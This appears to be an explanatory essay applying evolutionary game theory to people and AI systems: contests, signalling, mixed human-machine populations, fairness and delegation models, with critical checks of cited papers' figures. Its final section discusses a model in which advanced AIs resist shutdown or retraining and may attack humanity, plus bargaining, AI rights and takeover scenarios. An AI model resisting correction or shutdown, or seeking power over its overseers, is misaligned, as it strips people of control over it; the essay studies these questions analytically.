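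A model's predictions also depend on what players can observe. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) predicts that, for some payoffs, two populations can settle on a mixture of hawk and dove play if each player observes only her own opponent. That assumption may fit pedestrians who meet few robots better than a firm that pools data from its whole fleet.

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof also suggest that people and AI may come to respect each other's domains. This is easier to reconcile with Selten's result. For example, pedestrians could give way to robots at loading bays, and robots could give way to pedestrians everywhere else. Each place would have a pure outcome, although the average across the city would look mixed.

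### The simulation in *Serious Games*

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof accompany their argument with SOHAI-Chess, a program that simulates people dealing with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in health policy and regulation. It runs Hawk–Dove, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the war of attrition, in which each player tries to outwait the other.

The default values for the simulated person come from an earlier review of eight papers on decision-making in health services. Each trait's value is the share of those papers that mention it. Rationality gets 0.88 because seven of the eight papers mention it, and compassion gets 0.25 because two do. Adaptation, which helps determine how the person adjusts to the AI, gets 0.13 because one paper mentions it. These values measure how often researchers discuss a trait, which may have little to do with how strongly it affects people's choices.

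The AI's values for cooperation, memory and cost tolerance come from published research, and its capability score comes from benchmarks. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof could not measure learning and autonomy from the literature, so they assumed values based on published design principles and training objectives. They also assumed that conflict does more harm when the AI is more capable, so raising Claude's capability moves the result towards cooperation.

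The simulation predicted cooperation in Hawk–Dove for Claude, yet Doreswamy and Horstmanshof write in their discussion that it points to mixed equilibria between people and AI. They describe the simulation as illustrative and say its value lies more in the range of settings where others could use it than in any single prediction. It has a more basic problem as a test of an evolutionary prediction, because it contains only one human agent and one AI agent. The two agents adjust to each other over many rounds, but there is no population in which a strategy could spread.

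### Contests of waiting

Suppose a customer wants a refund and a company's support program keeps asking for more information. This is a war of attrition, because neither can hurt the other and whoever holds out longer wins.

As in the contests of persistence that Maynard Smith and Price analysed, the mixed equilibrium has each side quit at random, at a rate that makes one more moment of waiting gain as much as it costs. If waiting costs 1 per unit of time, the prize is v, and S(t) is the probability that an opponent is still waiting at time t, this means

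−vS′(t)/S(t) = 1

so S(t) = exp(−t/v), an exponential distribution with an average of v. Two contestants who follow this rule each win v/2 on average. Their contests also last v/2 on average, so the waiting uses up the whole prize.

In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) explained that the prize in a contest is the advantage of winning over losing. Even when a territory is valuable, the prize may be small if the losing bird can nest somewhere only slightly worse.

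Male dung flies fit the model well. They gather at cow pats to meet females, and fewer females arrive as a pat goes stale, so each male has to decide when to leave. Maynard Smith and Parker report that the males' staying times followed the expected distribution, and that those who left early mated about as often as those who left late. All the males were in the same position, as the model assumes.

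Suppose the refund is worth 30 to both the customer and the program, but a minute of waiting costs the customer 1 and the program only 0.05. In the mixed equilibrium, each side quits at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between waiting and quitting, so the program gives in at a rate of 1/30 per minute and the customer at 0.05/30, or 1/600. The customer would be prepared to wait ten hours on average and would win 95 per cent of disputes, even though waiting costs her twenty times as much. Anyone who has dealt with such a program will doubt this result. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998) says the trick is to discover which game the animal is playing.

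Selten's result implies that the mixture is not evolutionarily stable here anyway, because the two sides always have different roles. Maynard Smith showed that a rule based on roles can be stable instead. Suppose one contestant in every pair sees the label A and the other sees B, with equal chances. The rule "wait longer than the prize is worth if A, leave at once if B" is an ESS. Players who follow it win half their contests without waiting, for an average of v/2. A mutant that ignores the label and waits for a time m wins just as often, but loses m whenever it meets an A, so it averages (v − m)/2. The opposite rule, in which B waits and A leaves, is equally stable.

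The label need not affect who would win a longer contest. Maynard Smith describes an experiment with hamadryas baboons in which a male had 15 minutes to bond with a female before a rival who had been watching joined them. The rival left the pair alone. When the experimenter swapped the males' roles and used a different female, the male who arrived first again kept the female.

So the refund dispute should end quickly, with either the customer giving up or the program paying. The first outcome is more likely because the program loses little by waiting, but a well-known rule that companies must pay within a week could establish the second. Either convention works only if both sides know that one of them is a program, so a customer who thinks she is dealing with a human clerk can't follow it.

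The threat also has to be real. Parker and Rubenstein found in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that such conventions are stable only if the side that stands its ground would do enough damage in a contest. If customers always gave up immediately, the program would never have to hold out for long, so retraining it for another purpose could remove that behaviour without anyone noticing.

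Doreswamy and Horstmanshof also recognise that the war of attrition can lead to asymmetric equilibria and conventions for sharing. Their evidence about machines is weaker. They write that DeepMind's agents learned sophisticated ways of withdrawing from contests over computing resources, but the paper they cite is about symmetric zero-sum games. A war of attrition isn't zero-sum, because both sides lose something by waiting.

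### Honest signals and bluff

Contestants cannot avoid the waiting by announcing how long they will last. If opponents believed these announcements, everyone would claim they would wait forever. Even if contestants could only tell the truth, an opponent who heard a short time would outlast it. Maynard Smith therefore predicted that animals would display at constant intensity until they gave up. He cited a study of Siamese fighting fish in which eventual winners and losers did not differ consistently until close to the end.

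A signal can stay honest if senders would lose more than they gain by faking it. The economist Michael Spence made this argument about education in 1973, and the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a related idea about animal displays two years later. Suppose a firm gains 5 for every invoice total that customers trust, and can offer to pay 100 for every error. If its system makes errors in 1 per cent of totals, the guarantee costs an average of 1 per total, so it is worth offering. A firm whose system makes errors in 20 per cent would pay an average of 20 per total and would not offer it. Customers can therefore tell from the guarantee which system is reliable.

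If the payment per error were only 20, the guarantee would cost the unreliable firm 4 per total. Both firms would offer it, and customers would learn nothing from it. If the payment were above 500, neither firm would offer it. The cost of the guarantee also depends on how many errors customers find. If they found only one in ten, a payment of 100 would cost the unreliable firm 2 per total, and it would offer the guarantee too.

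Maynard Smith and Parker studied features such as manes, which make an animal look bigger without making it stronger. If opponents can't tell the difference, these features spread. If some animals can tell, most populations, but not all, will come to rely on real strength instead. Seeing through a bluff helps an animal win some contests but also draws it into fights it would otherwise avoid. When the two kinds of contest are equally common, animals that can detect bluff spread only if the harm from an injury is less than twice the value of the prize.

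A chatbot's confident wording resembles a mane if it makes wrong answers look as reliable as right ones. It takes almost no effort to produce, and if users prefer it, developers have a reason to keep it. Whether users learn to ignore the wording depends on how often they find out that an answer was wrong and how hard answers are to check.

The frequency of bluffing may also never stabilise. A mantis shrimp that has just shed its shell cannot win a fight, but it sometimes threatens intruders anyway. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues analysed a model in which threats benefit the shrimp when intruders retreat, and attacks benefit intruders when many threats are bluffs. For a range of payoffs, the frequencies of bluffing and attacking cycled. The bookkeeper's inspection game has the same circular structure, so repeated retraining could produce similar cycles of shortcuts and checking.

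### Messages that cost nothing

Messages that don't themselves affect either side's payoff can still be informative if the two sides' interests are close enough. Suppose a customer needs between 0 and 10 litres of paint, with every amount equally likely, and only the shop's program can work out how much. She wants to buy exactly what she needs, while the program does best if she buys 1 litre more. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the amount she buys and the amount that side prefers.

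If she believed precise recommendations, the program would always add a litre. But it can honestly tell her whether the job is small, meaning under 3 litres, or large. She would then buy the average need for that size of job, which is 1.5 litres for a small one and 6.5 for a large one. When she needs 3 litres, the program does best if she buys 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so it does equally well with either answer. It does better with 1.5 if she needs less than 3 litres and with 6.5 if she needs more, so it never gains by lying.

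Her average squared error falls from 8.3 without advice to 3.1 with it. If the program did best when she bought at least 2.5 litres too much, no message could help her. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the general theory in 1982.

The conversations with GPT-5.2 also cost nothing, and they raised cooperation in a game where both sides could gain from keeping their promises.

### Partnerships between species

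Biologists call a relationship that benefits two species a mutualism. Soybean plants, for example, feed bacteria in their roots and receive nitrogen in return. Natural selection still favours a partner that takes the benefit and gives nothing back, unless something removes the advantage of doing so.

The simplest remedy is partner choice. Suppose that a partnership brings each side a benefit b per period, and that helping costs c. A partner who doesn't help saves c, but the other side notices and leaves with probability d per period, and finding a replacement takes w periods. A helper earns b − c per period, while a cheat averages b/(1 + dw). Helping is at least as good when

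dw ≥ c/(b − c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, dw must be at least 1/2. If users leave a careless AI service with probability d = 0.1 per month, then w, the time the developer takes to replace each of them, must be at least five months. If users can't judge the service's work, or can't take their records elsewhere, d is small. If new users arrive as fast as old ones leave, w is zero, and partner choice has no effect however quickly dissatisfied users leave. Public reviews raise both d and w, because they make poor work easier to notice and new users harder to find.

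Sanctions work within a partnership that continues. In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues kept bacteria in soybean roots from supplying nitrogen by replacing the air around them with a nitrogen-free mixture. The bacteria reproduced about half as much as usual, possibly because the plant cut their supply of oxygen. This kind of sanction requires the plant to treat good and bad partners differently, and it keeps the plant from wasting resources.

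A user who cancels a subscription also saves money. But one who writes a detailed fault report spends her own time mainly for the benefit of other users, so too few people may do it. A cancellation reduces the developer's revenue but doesn't show what went wrong, so it changes the software only if the developer works that out.

Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein argued in 1994 that supply and demand affect the terms on which animals cooperate, and called these arrangements biological markets. Cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, tend to give priority to clients that can visit other cleaners. AI users would get better terms if they could choose among several comparable services. But an AI program, unlike a cleaner fish, can serve as many users as its developer's computers can handle. One service could therefore take the whole market, leaving users with no alternative.

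Domestication may be a closer comparison than mutualism between independent species, because one side manages the other's reproduction. Developers choose which models to copy much as farmers choose which cattle to breed, which gives people more control over models than a soybean has over its bacteria. But breeding spreads whatever trait the breeder selects, so a developer who keeps the companion chatbot whose users stay longest will favour one that makes leaving painful as readily as one that does its users good.

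## Modelling populations in which people and machines mix

A delivery robot and a pedestrian always have different roles, but in other settings machines take the same role as people. Suppose an online writing club pairs its members at random to comment on each other's drafts, and some members are language-model programs. A member may be paired with a person one day and a program the next, and can pick up habits from either. Researchers call such a group a hybrid population.

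Researchers usually model a population of people and machines by fixing the machines' behaviour, letting people copy whoever earns more, and calculating which behaviours last. The machines influence people through the payoffs people get from interacting with them and through the behaviour people can copy from them.

### When cooperation pays

In the club, writing careful comments takes a member c = 1 in effort and is worth b = 4 to the partner. Two careful people get 3 each, and two careless people get 0 each. If only one takes care, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and because partners change every time, nobody can retaliate.

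Let m be the share of encounters that are with machines, and x the share of people who cooperate. If the machines always cooperate, the average payoffs are

Cooperator: (1 − m)xb + mb − c

Defector: (1 − m)xb + mb

The machines give everyone the same mb, so a defector stays ahead by c however many machines join. Now suppose that the machines check each member's record and help only cooperators. Defectors lose the term mb, and cooperators are ahead by

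mb − c

Cooperating therefore does better than defecting when m exceeds c/b, which is 1/4 here. If the machines misjudge a fraction e of members, the advantage of cooperating shrinks to mb(1 − 2e) − c. If they misjudge one member in ten, the machines' share has to exceed 31 per cent.

Machines that help selectively can leave people better or worse off than machines that always help, depending on m. At m = 0.3, everyone ends up cooperating with selective machines present and gets 3, whereas people who defect among always-helpful machines would get 1.2. At m = 0.2, there are too few selective machines, so everyone defects and people get 0, compared with 0.8 among always-helpful machines.

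### How a behaviour takes over a small population

The replicator equation assumes an infinite population, but in a club with 100 human members chance matters too. For finite populations like this, modellers use a Moran process, which replaces one individual at a time. In the version for social learning, each step picks one person and one role model at random, and the formula from LaCroix and Mohseni's model gives the probability that the person copies the role model. Modellers usually write the formula's λ as β and call it the selection strength. If the role model earns 1 more than the person, the person copies with probability 0.52 at β = 0.1, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5. If the role model earns 1 less, the probabilities are 0.48, 0.27 and 0.01. When selection is weak, payoffs therefore barely affect whether people copy.

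The fixation probability is the chance that a behaviour starting with one person spreads to everyone. If the new behaviour earns d more than the old one throughout, and there are N people who copy only one another, it is

(1 − exp(−βd))/(1 − exp(−Nβd))

When d is zero the formula doesn't apply, and the chance is simply 1/N.

Take the selective machines at m = 0.3, where cooperators are ahead by 0.2. With N = 100 and β = 0.1, a lone cooperator takes over a club of defectors with probability 2.3 per cent, and a lone defector takes over a club of cooperators with probability 0.3 per cent. If people rarely try anything new, the club is nearly always uniform, and it spends about 88 per cent of its time with everyone cooperating. With always-helpful machines, a lone cooperator succeeds about once in 210,000 attempts and a lone defector about once in ten. (These figures ignore a small correction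 for the fact that nobody is paired with herself.)

### When people can copy the machines

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) adds the possibility that people imitate machines as well as each other. It calls machines that always cooperate "Samaritan" and those that help only cooperators "discriminatory".

A Samaritan machine now has a second effect, because a defector may pick it as a role model. Defectors become cooperators in proportion to (1 − x)[x(1 − m) + m], where the extra m is the machines. Cooperators become defectors in proportion to x(1 − x)(1 − m)exp(βc), where the exponential reflects the defectors' higher payoff. The two flows balance when

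x = m/((1 − m)(exp(βc) − 1))

If this comes to 1 or more, everyone cooperates, which happens once m reaches 1 − exp(−βc). That threshold follows from the paper's general formula. A simplified version printed below the general formula falls as β rises, which contradicts both that formula and the paper's results.

Discriminatory machines set no example in this model, because each one does whatever the person facing it does. They work only through payoffs, so the 1/4 threshold still applies. In a very large population that starts with some cooperators, the share of people who end up cooperating is:

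| Selection strength | Samaritan, m = 0.1 | Discriminatory, m = 0.1 | Samaritan, m = 0.3 | Discriminatory, m = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| β = 1 | 6% | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| β = 5 | under 0.1% | 0% | 0.3% | 100% |

Booker and colleagues found the same pattern with 100 people. Samaritan machines did better under weak selection, even in smaller numbers, and discriminatory machines did better under strong selection. In some simulations, players met only their neighbours, either on a grid of 2,500 sites or on networks of 1,000 members, a few of them highly connected. Samaritan machines again produced a lot of cooperation under weak selection, but barely prevented complete defection under strong selection.

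They conclude that Samaritan machines suit "slow-moving" societies, where people are wary of change, but the formula doesn't support that description. At β = 0.1, people switch to a habit with a lower payoff nearly as readily as to one with a higher payoff, and the Samaritans' success depends on that indifference to payoffs. A society that resisted change would revise its habits less often, which would delay the outcome without altering it.

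The result also assumes that people imitate machines as readily as they imitate other people. In an extension of the model, Booker and colleagues let people weigh a machine's payoff differently from a person's. If club members never imitated the programs, Samaritans would again have no effect.

### Fairness in groups

Modellers have asked the same questions about fairness, using the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so the proposer would offer almost nothing.

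In *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019) studied a version of the ultimatum game in which one proposer makes an offer to a group, and the group shares the money if enough members accept. They ran an online experiment with groups of 5 and 10 in which either one member or every member had to accept, and collected choices from 100 people for each combination of group size and rule. People acted more fairly when the rule required more acceptances.

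Suppose a proposer can offer a group of responders either half of a sum, which everybody accepts, or a tenth. The low offer leaves the proposer with 0.9 of the sum instead of 0.5 if it is accepted, so it earns more on average when the group accepts it more than 56 per cent of the time. If there are four responders and all must agree, the low offer loses its advantage once 14 per cent of responders refuse low offers. If only one of the four must agree, it keeps its advantage until 82 per cent refuse.

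Santos and colleagues then built a model in which people imitate three strategies. Pro-social players offer and demand a high share, asocial players offer and accept a low share, and generous players offer a high share but accept a low one. Adding a few machines with a fixed pro-social strategy made fairness more stable, even when a single acceptance was enough. Payoffs in this game never exceed 1, and the main results use β = 1, so payoffs influenced people only weakly. That may be why a few machines had such a large effect, although the results were similar at β = 2.

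### Fairness when each side has its own role

People in that model take turns as proposer and responder, but an employer and a job applicant don't usually swap places. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the roles. Its model has 100 human proposers, who offer either 0.5 or 0.1, and 100 human receivers, who either insist on 0.5 or accept 0.1. People copy other people and machines in their own role.

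They compared machines that always offer half, machines that refuse anything less than half, and discriminatory proposers that predict a receiver's demand and offer half only to those who insist on it. Under weak selection (β = 0.1), a single strict receiver was enough to make both human populations fair. A single generous proposer made the human proposers fair but only some of the receivers strict. Strong selection gave these results:

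| Type of machine | Number needed at β = 100, as reported | Number at which fairness starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Generous proposer | No number works | Never |
| Strict receiver | About 58 | More than 80 |
| Discriminatory proposer | About 8 | More than 25 |

The last column comes from the payoffs in a population where all the people are unfair. When the machines are generous proposers, receivers never gain by insisting on half, because lenient receivers get the same half from the machines and also get 0.1 from people. With M strict machines, a low offer earns a proposer 0.9 × 100/(100 + M), which falls below 0.5 when M passes 80. With M discriminatory proposers, a strict receiver averages 0.5 × M/(100 + M), which exceeds the lenient receiver's 0.1 when M passes 25.

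The reported numbers are much lower and look doubtful. With 58 strict receivers and no other machines, low offers still earn 0.57. Under the formula that Song and colleagues use, the chance that one fair proposer then takes over the unfair population is about 1 in 10²⁹⁹. That is close to the smallest number that ordinary software can represent, so rounding may have produced the threshold. The ranking of the three types is more reliable than the counts because it is the same in both columns.

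Across a wide range of payoffs and selection strengths, Song and colleagues report almost complete fairness in about 88 per cent of cases with the unconditional machines and 50 per cent with the discriminatory ones. The unconditional cases included up to 200 machines and the discriminatory ones at most 100, so the difference doesn't show that unconditional machines are more dependable. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they assume perfect prediction and leave out the cost of running the machines.

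A more basic difficulty is that, without machines, these models predict far less fairness than real people show. According to *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023), imitation in the ultimatum game often leads to highly unfair outcomes, with offers and demands both falling towards zero. Song and colleagues' population is also entirely unfair at β = 1 without machines. Yet real proposers offer around 40 to 50 per cent, and about half of responders refuse offers below 20 per cent, as Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*. The models may therefore exaggerate how much machines can improve people's fairness.

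### Delegation that spreads

Machines that aren't members of the population can also change how people treat one another. A club member might have a chatbot write her comments and send them without reading them. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* describes five ways to use such a system. People can use its output to prompt their own reasoning, develop a text with it, check its answers before using them, check only when the stakes are high, or accept nearly everything. They switch strategies depending on how much they trust the system, which errors they notice and how much effort checking takes.

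The paper treats the choice between responsible and delegated use as a prisoner's dilemma among users. Everyone benefits from living among people who check, but each saves time by not checking. It gives the individual benefit of delegating as

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

where n is the level of adoption, P(n) the quality of the results, C the effort involved and r the gain from working the same way as others. Quality falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

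The paper gives no numbers, but a small example shows what the formula implies. Let n be the share of people who delegate. Suppose delegated work has quality 10 − 6n and takes effort 2, while checked work always has quality 10 and takes effort 4. With r = 2, delegating is worth 5 − n and checking is worth 4.5 − 2n. As in the prisoner's dilemma the paper describes, each person does better by delegating, whatever n is, but everyone gets 4 if all delegate and 4.5 if all check.

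With r = 4, delegating is now worth 5 + n and checking 6.5 − 4n, so checking is better as long as fewer than 30 per cent delegate. If all check, nobody wants to stop, and each gets 6.5. If more than 30 per cent delegate, the rest follow until all do, and each gets 6. Someone who then went back to checking while everyone else delegated would get 2.5. The economist Brian Arthur called this kind of trap "lock-in", in which an inferior technology survives because so many people already use it.

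The paper uses the term for both situations, but they need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, an employer who wants people to check has to keep rewarding them for it, because they will stop when the reward ends. In the second game, a temporary rule is enough if it gets more than 70 per cent of people checking, since the others then have their own reason to check.

The paper considers three outcomes plausible. Everyone could delegate, a lasting minority of careful users could prevent that, or institutions could require people to disclose their use of AI and show where their information came from. The paper has no simulation or data to show which is most likely.

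### People who learn from their own results

All the quantitative population models so far assume that people copy others who earn more. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which imitation accounted for about 62 per cent of people's choices of strategy. They also cite evidence that people often respond to what others do rather than to their earnings, which are harder to see.

The alternative they review is reinforcement learning, in which each player learns by trial and error. In Q-learning, a common version, a player keeps a score for each action in each situation and updates it after every round:

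new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (payoff + γ × best score available next)

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the weight on the future. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such players learn to cooperate when α is low, so that they value past experience, and γ is high, so that they look ahead. Similar conditions produce trust and fair offers, even without machines to promote them.

In the writing club, the machines' effect depends heavily on how members learn. A member who learned only from her own payoffs would find that carelessness earns 1 more than care among Samaritan machines, so their example would not influence her. Among discriminatory machines, she would find that care earns more once m exceeds 1/4, the same threshold as before. If members instead copied whatever they saw, regardless of payoffs, discriminatory machines would lose their influence, and even a few Samaritans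 would eventually convert everyone to care.

Even a moderate amount of trial and error can eliminate most of the cooperation that Samaritan machines produce. Suppose that people who reconsider their strategy copy someone else 62 per cent of the time, with β = 0.1, and otherwise adopt the strategy with the highest payoff. With 10 per cent Samaritan machines, about 7 per cent of people would cooperate, compared with 100 per cent if they only copied. The 1/4 threshold for discriminatory machines still holds under these conditions, so it is the safer of the two predictions.

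Zheng and colleagues call the two kinds of learning complementary, and some models that mix them produce more cooperation than either alone. The researchers acknowledge that the foundations of the reinforcement-learning approach need more direct experimental testing, and that other models of imperfect reasoning may fit the same behaviour.

### Machines that never change

In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) defend modelling machines with one fixed rule against another possible objection, that such machines have little in common with a language model that talks, remembers and gets regular updates. They argue that very simple machines are enough to change what people do. In one experiment, a small fraction of bots that behaved randomly improved people's coordination on a network. In another, players who always cooperated stabilised cooperation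 in a repeated dilemma. Simple machines also keep the mathematics manageable, which helps researchers see why a population changes.

This is a good reason to study simple machines, but it doesn't show that complicated ones have the same effects. The reply also comes partly from the modellers, since The Anh Han co-authored both the Samaritan model and the one with specialised roles. Han and colleagues concede that current models leave out differences among people and among machines, changes in the law, and the possibility that one company coordinates many machines.

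The most serious omission is probably that these models ignore who owns the machines. Samaritan machines lose c in every encounter and get nothing back from defectors, so a firm that paid for them would have a reason to change them. If the machines' share was below 1/4 and the firm retrained them to help only cooperators, cooperation could collapse. It is reasonable to assume that the machines' rule stays fixed for the weeks between updates, but these models describe where a population ends up after many rounds of copying.

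Some machines act for individual people, who choose how the machine behaves. Han and colleagues describe experiments in which groups had to reach a shared target to avoid a loss. Groups succeeded more often when members picked or programmed an agent to play for them, apparently because this committed them to a plan. But members' gains were very unequal, and most said they would rather play for themselves. In other experiments, delegating to machines made dishonesty more common. In cases like these, a modeller could treat the choice of program as the strategy that people copy.

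### Predictions tested on people

Santos and colleagues tested their prediction about group decision rules on people, but the experiment included no machines. Their prediction that a few pro-social machines would make people fairer comes only from their model. Song and colleagues report no human data, and Booker and colleagues call for large experiments in several countries.

The closest evidence on Samaritans, machines that always cooperate, is discouraging. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people cooperated less with language models that always cooperated than with fair ones. Han and colleagues also mention an evolutionary model in which people became less cooperative when they saw the machines as cooperative enough. But Wang and colleagues did not design their experiment to test whether people copy a machine's example.

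A direct test could use the club's payoffs, give participants new partners in every round, and make 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of those partners machines. Cooperation with discriminatory machines should rise sharply between 20 and 30 per cent. To test Samaritans, the researchers would need to show one group of participants only what other players did, and a second group what those players earned as well. If the imitation models are right, Samaritans should do much better in the first group, where participants can copy a careful partner without learning that careless partners earned more.

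## Modelling bargaining, conflict and coalitions

The machines in the writing club followed fixed rules and had nothing of their own to gain or lose. If a machine has its own goals, can plan how to reach them and is hard to switch off, people may have to bargain with it or fight it.

### Attack or ignore

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models humanity and advanced AI systems as the players in a two-player game. The model covers AIs of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but which couldn't be sure of winning a conflict with few losses. Each player can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Switching an AI off or retraining it counts as an attack, because either would stop it from reaching its current goals. Humanity's payoff comes first in each cell.

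| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These are the payoffs from Ann and Ben's parcel game multiplied by a thousand, so attacking dominates and both sides attack.

Salib and Goldstein trace the payoffs to current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A developer whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist, and if it resists, governments will side with the developer. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't deter it, because it already expects to be switched off.

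Salib and Goldstein assume that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. They acknowledge that other games could describe it, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Trade in place of conflict

One proposal is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. In the model, people would still exploit the AIs but less harshly, which would transfer to the AIs some of the 5,000 that people get from an unopposed attack. The AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to attacking, and people need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AIs to ignoring them. Both are possible only if an unopposed attack is worth more than 4,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since everything it gives the AIs comes out of people's payoff.

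Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. Each trade in their model gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have had by attacking a peaceful opponent.

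They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only when δ is at least 0.9994. The value of future trades could then fall by about 20 per cent a year if trades were daily, but by only 0.7 per cent if they were monthly. The argument therefore depends on trades being frequent or individually large.

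The model also assumes that an attacker's final payoff replaces its earlier earnings. In a three-round version, an attack on a peaceful opponent brings a total of 10, while three honoured contracts bring 12. But an attacker that kept the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds would finish with 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round, and cooperation would fail in each earlier round too, as it does when Ann and Ben know which swap is their last. An open-ended game avoids this only while each side expects future trade to be worth more than an attack.

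Even when trade is worth more, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. The game has become a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to. Suppose that peaceful trade is worth X in total and that one side thinks the other will attack with probability q. Trading is better when

q < (X − 5,000)/(X − 4,000)

When X is 5,001, a suspicion of 0.1 per cent is enough to make attacking better. That threshold rises to 50 per cent when X is 6,000 and 83 per cent when it is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become far larger than this. They also argue that granting rights early, while people could still exploit the AIs, would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions because people would be giving something up.

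### More players, and what they need from each other

Humanity does not make decisions as a single player. Salib and Goldstein themselves note that a company keeps the benefit of replacing an AI while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. Suppose that a replacement earns the company 10 and has a 1 per cent chance of starting a conflict that costs humanity 5,000, of which the company bears 5. The expected loss from conflict is 50 for humanity and 0.05 for the company, so the company goes ahead. A right to sue would answer part of this objection, because it would make the company pay for destroying the AI.

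Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI copies with the same goals would act as one player if they could coordinate, and that the first such system might crowd out investment in others. If there were 70 independent AIs instead, and each had a 0.99 probability of remaining peaceful, the probability that all of them would do so is only about 0.5. But the peaceful AIs would have their own trade to protect, so they might help people stop an attacker.

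Dependence on the other side can also change the game before any trade takes place. If people and AIs need each other so much that an unopposed attack is worth only 2,500 to either, each does better by leaving a peaceful opponent alone, and peace is an equilibrium even in a single round. This works only if both sides are dependent. If an unopposed attack is worth 2,500 to people but still 5,000 to the AIs, the AIs do better by attacking no matter what people do, so people attack too.

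Whether AIs would need people depends on what AIs are short of. Suppose an AI's computing chips could spend an hour either controlling a repair robot or doing other work worth 1,000 to the AI. If a person will do the repair for 300, the AI gains by hiring her and using the chips for the other work, even if the robot would do the repair better. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Salib and Goldstein argue that it could persist even once AIs are better than people at every task. The argument fails if the AI is short of something that people also consume, such as energy, because the AI would then gain by taking people's supply.

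### The bargaining range

Conflict destroys resources, which usually leaves room for a deal. Suppose that people and a machine want the same 100 units. In a conflict, the machine would win all of them with probability 0.3, and each side would lose 10 units.

Machine's average payoff from conflict: 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20

People's average payoff from conflict: 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60

Both sides do better with any split that gives the machine between 20 and 40 than by fighting. The width of this bargaining range, 20, equals their combined losses from fighting. Salib and Goldstein use a similar example to argue that even a very capable AI would have reason to settle. People could still get little from a settlement, however. If the machine would win with probability 0.99 and suffer no losses from fighting, it would accept no less than 99.

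If there is always a deal that is better than fighting, it is puzzling that rational players ever fight. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) summarises three explanations that the political scientist James Fearon gave for wars between states. The two sides may be unable to commit to a settlement, may gain by misrepresenting private information, or may be fighting over something they can't divide.

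Clifton considers the third explanation the least plausible, citing an argument by Robert Powell. If the two sides agree on their chances, they can let a trusted simulation of the war decide who gets the prize, and both avoid the losses from fighting. In the example, the machine would win the simulation 30 per cent of the time. But if the people lost, they would get 0 by accepting the result and 60 on average by fighting, so this solution also needs a commitment to accept the result.

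### When the machine's power is growing

Suppose the machine's chance of winning rises later from 0.3 to 0.7. Conflict is then worth 60 to it, so it can demand at least 60, whatever the two sides agreed before.

An expected rise in a machine's power can make people fight early. Suppose 100 units arrive each year for three years, the winner of a conflict takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. The machine's chance of winning is 0.3 in the first year and 0.7 afterwards. If people attack at once, they average 0.7 × 300 − 10 = 200. If they wait, the machine can insist on at least 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 over the last two years. Even if it took nothing in the first year, people would get at most 170, so they do better by attacking at once.

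The machine averages only 80 from that early conflict, so both sides would prefer a deal that gave it 90 over the three years. But from the second year it could get more by threatening to fight, and people know this. For the deal to hold, the machine would have to bind itself in advance to accept less than it could later demand.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this trap because it adds to the total instead of dividing it. In the example, if trade adds g units for each year of peace, people who wait can keep up to 170 + 3g units. When g is 10, this equals the 200 units they would get from attacking. If the machine's chance were going to rise to 0.95, trade would have to add about 27 units a year.

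Trade could also make the machine's power grow faster, because an AI that can own property could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if they turned a moderately powerful AI into one with nothing left to fear or gain from people. They propose attaching duties to the rights. AIs would have to disclose how they use computing power, and could not improve their own abilities without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI to gain power, since the breach might not have harmed anyone yet. In the three-year example, such a duty could hold the machine's chance at 0.3, but only if people could detect a breach before the balance shifted. People could also make sure the AI still had something to lose from conflict, for instance with an off switch, even if it worked only some of the time.

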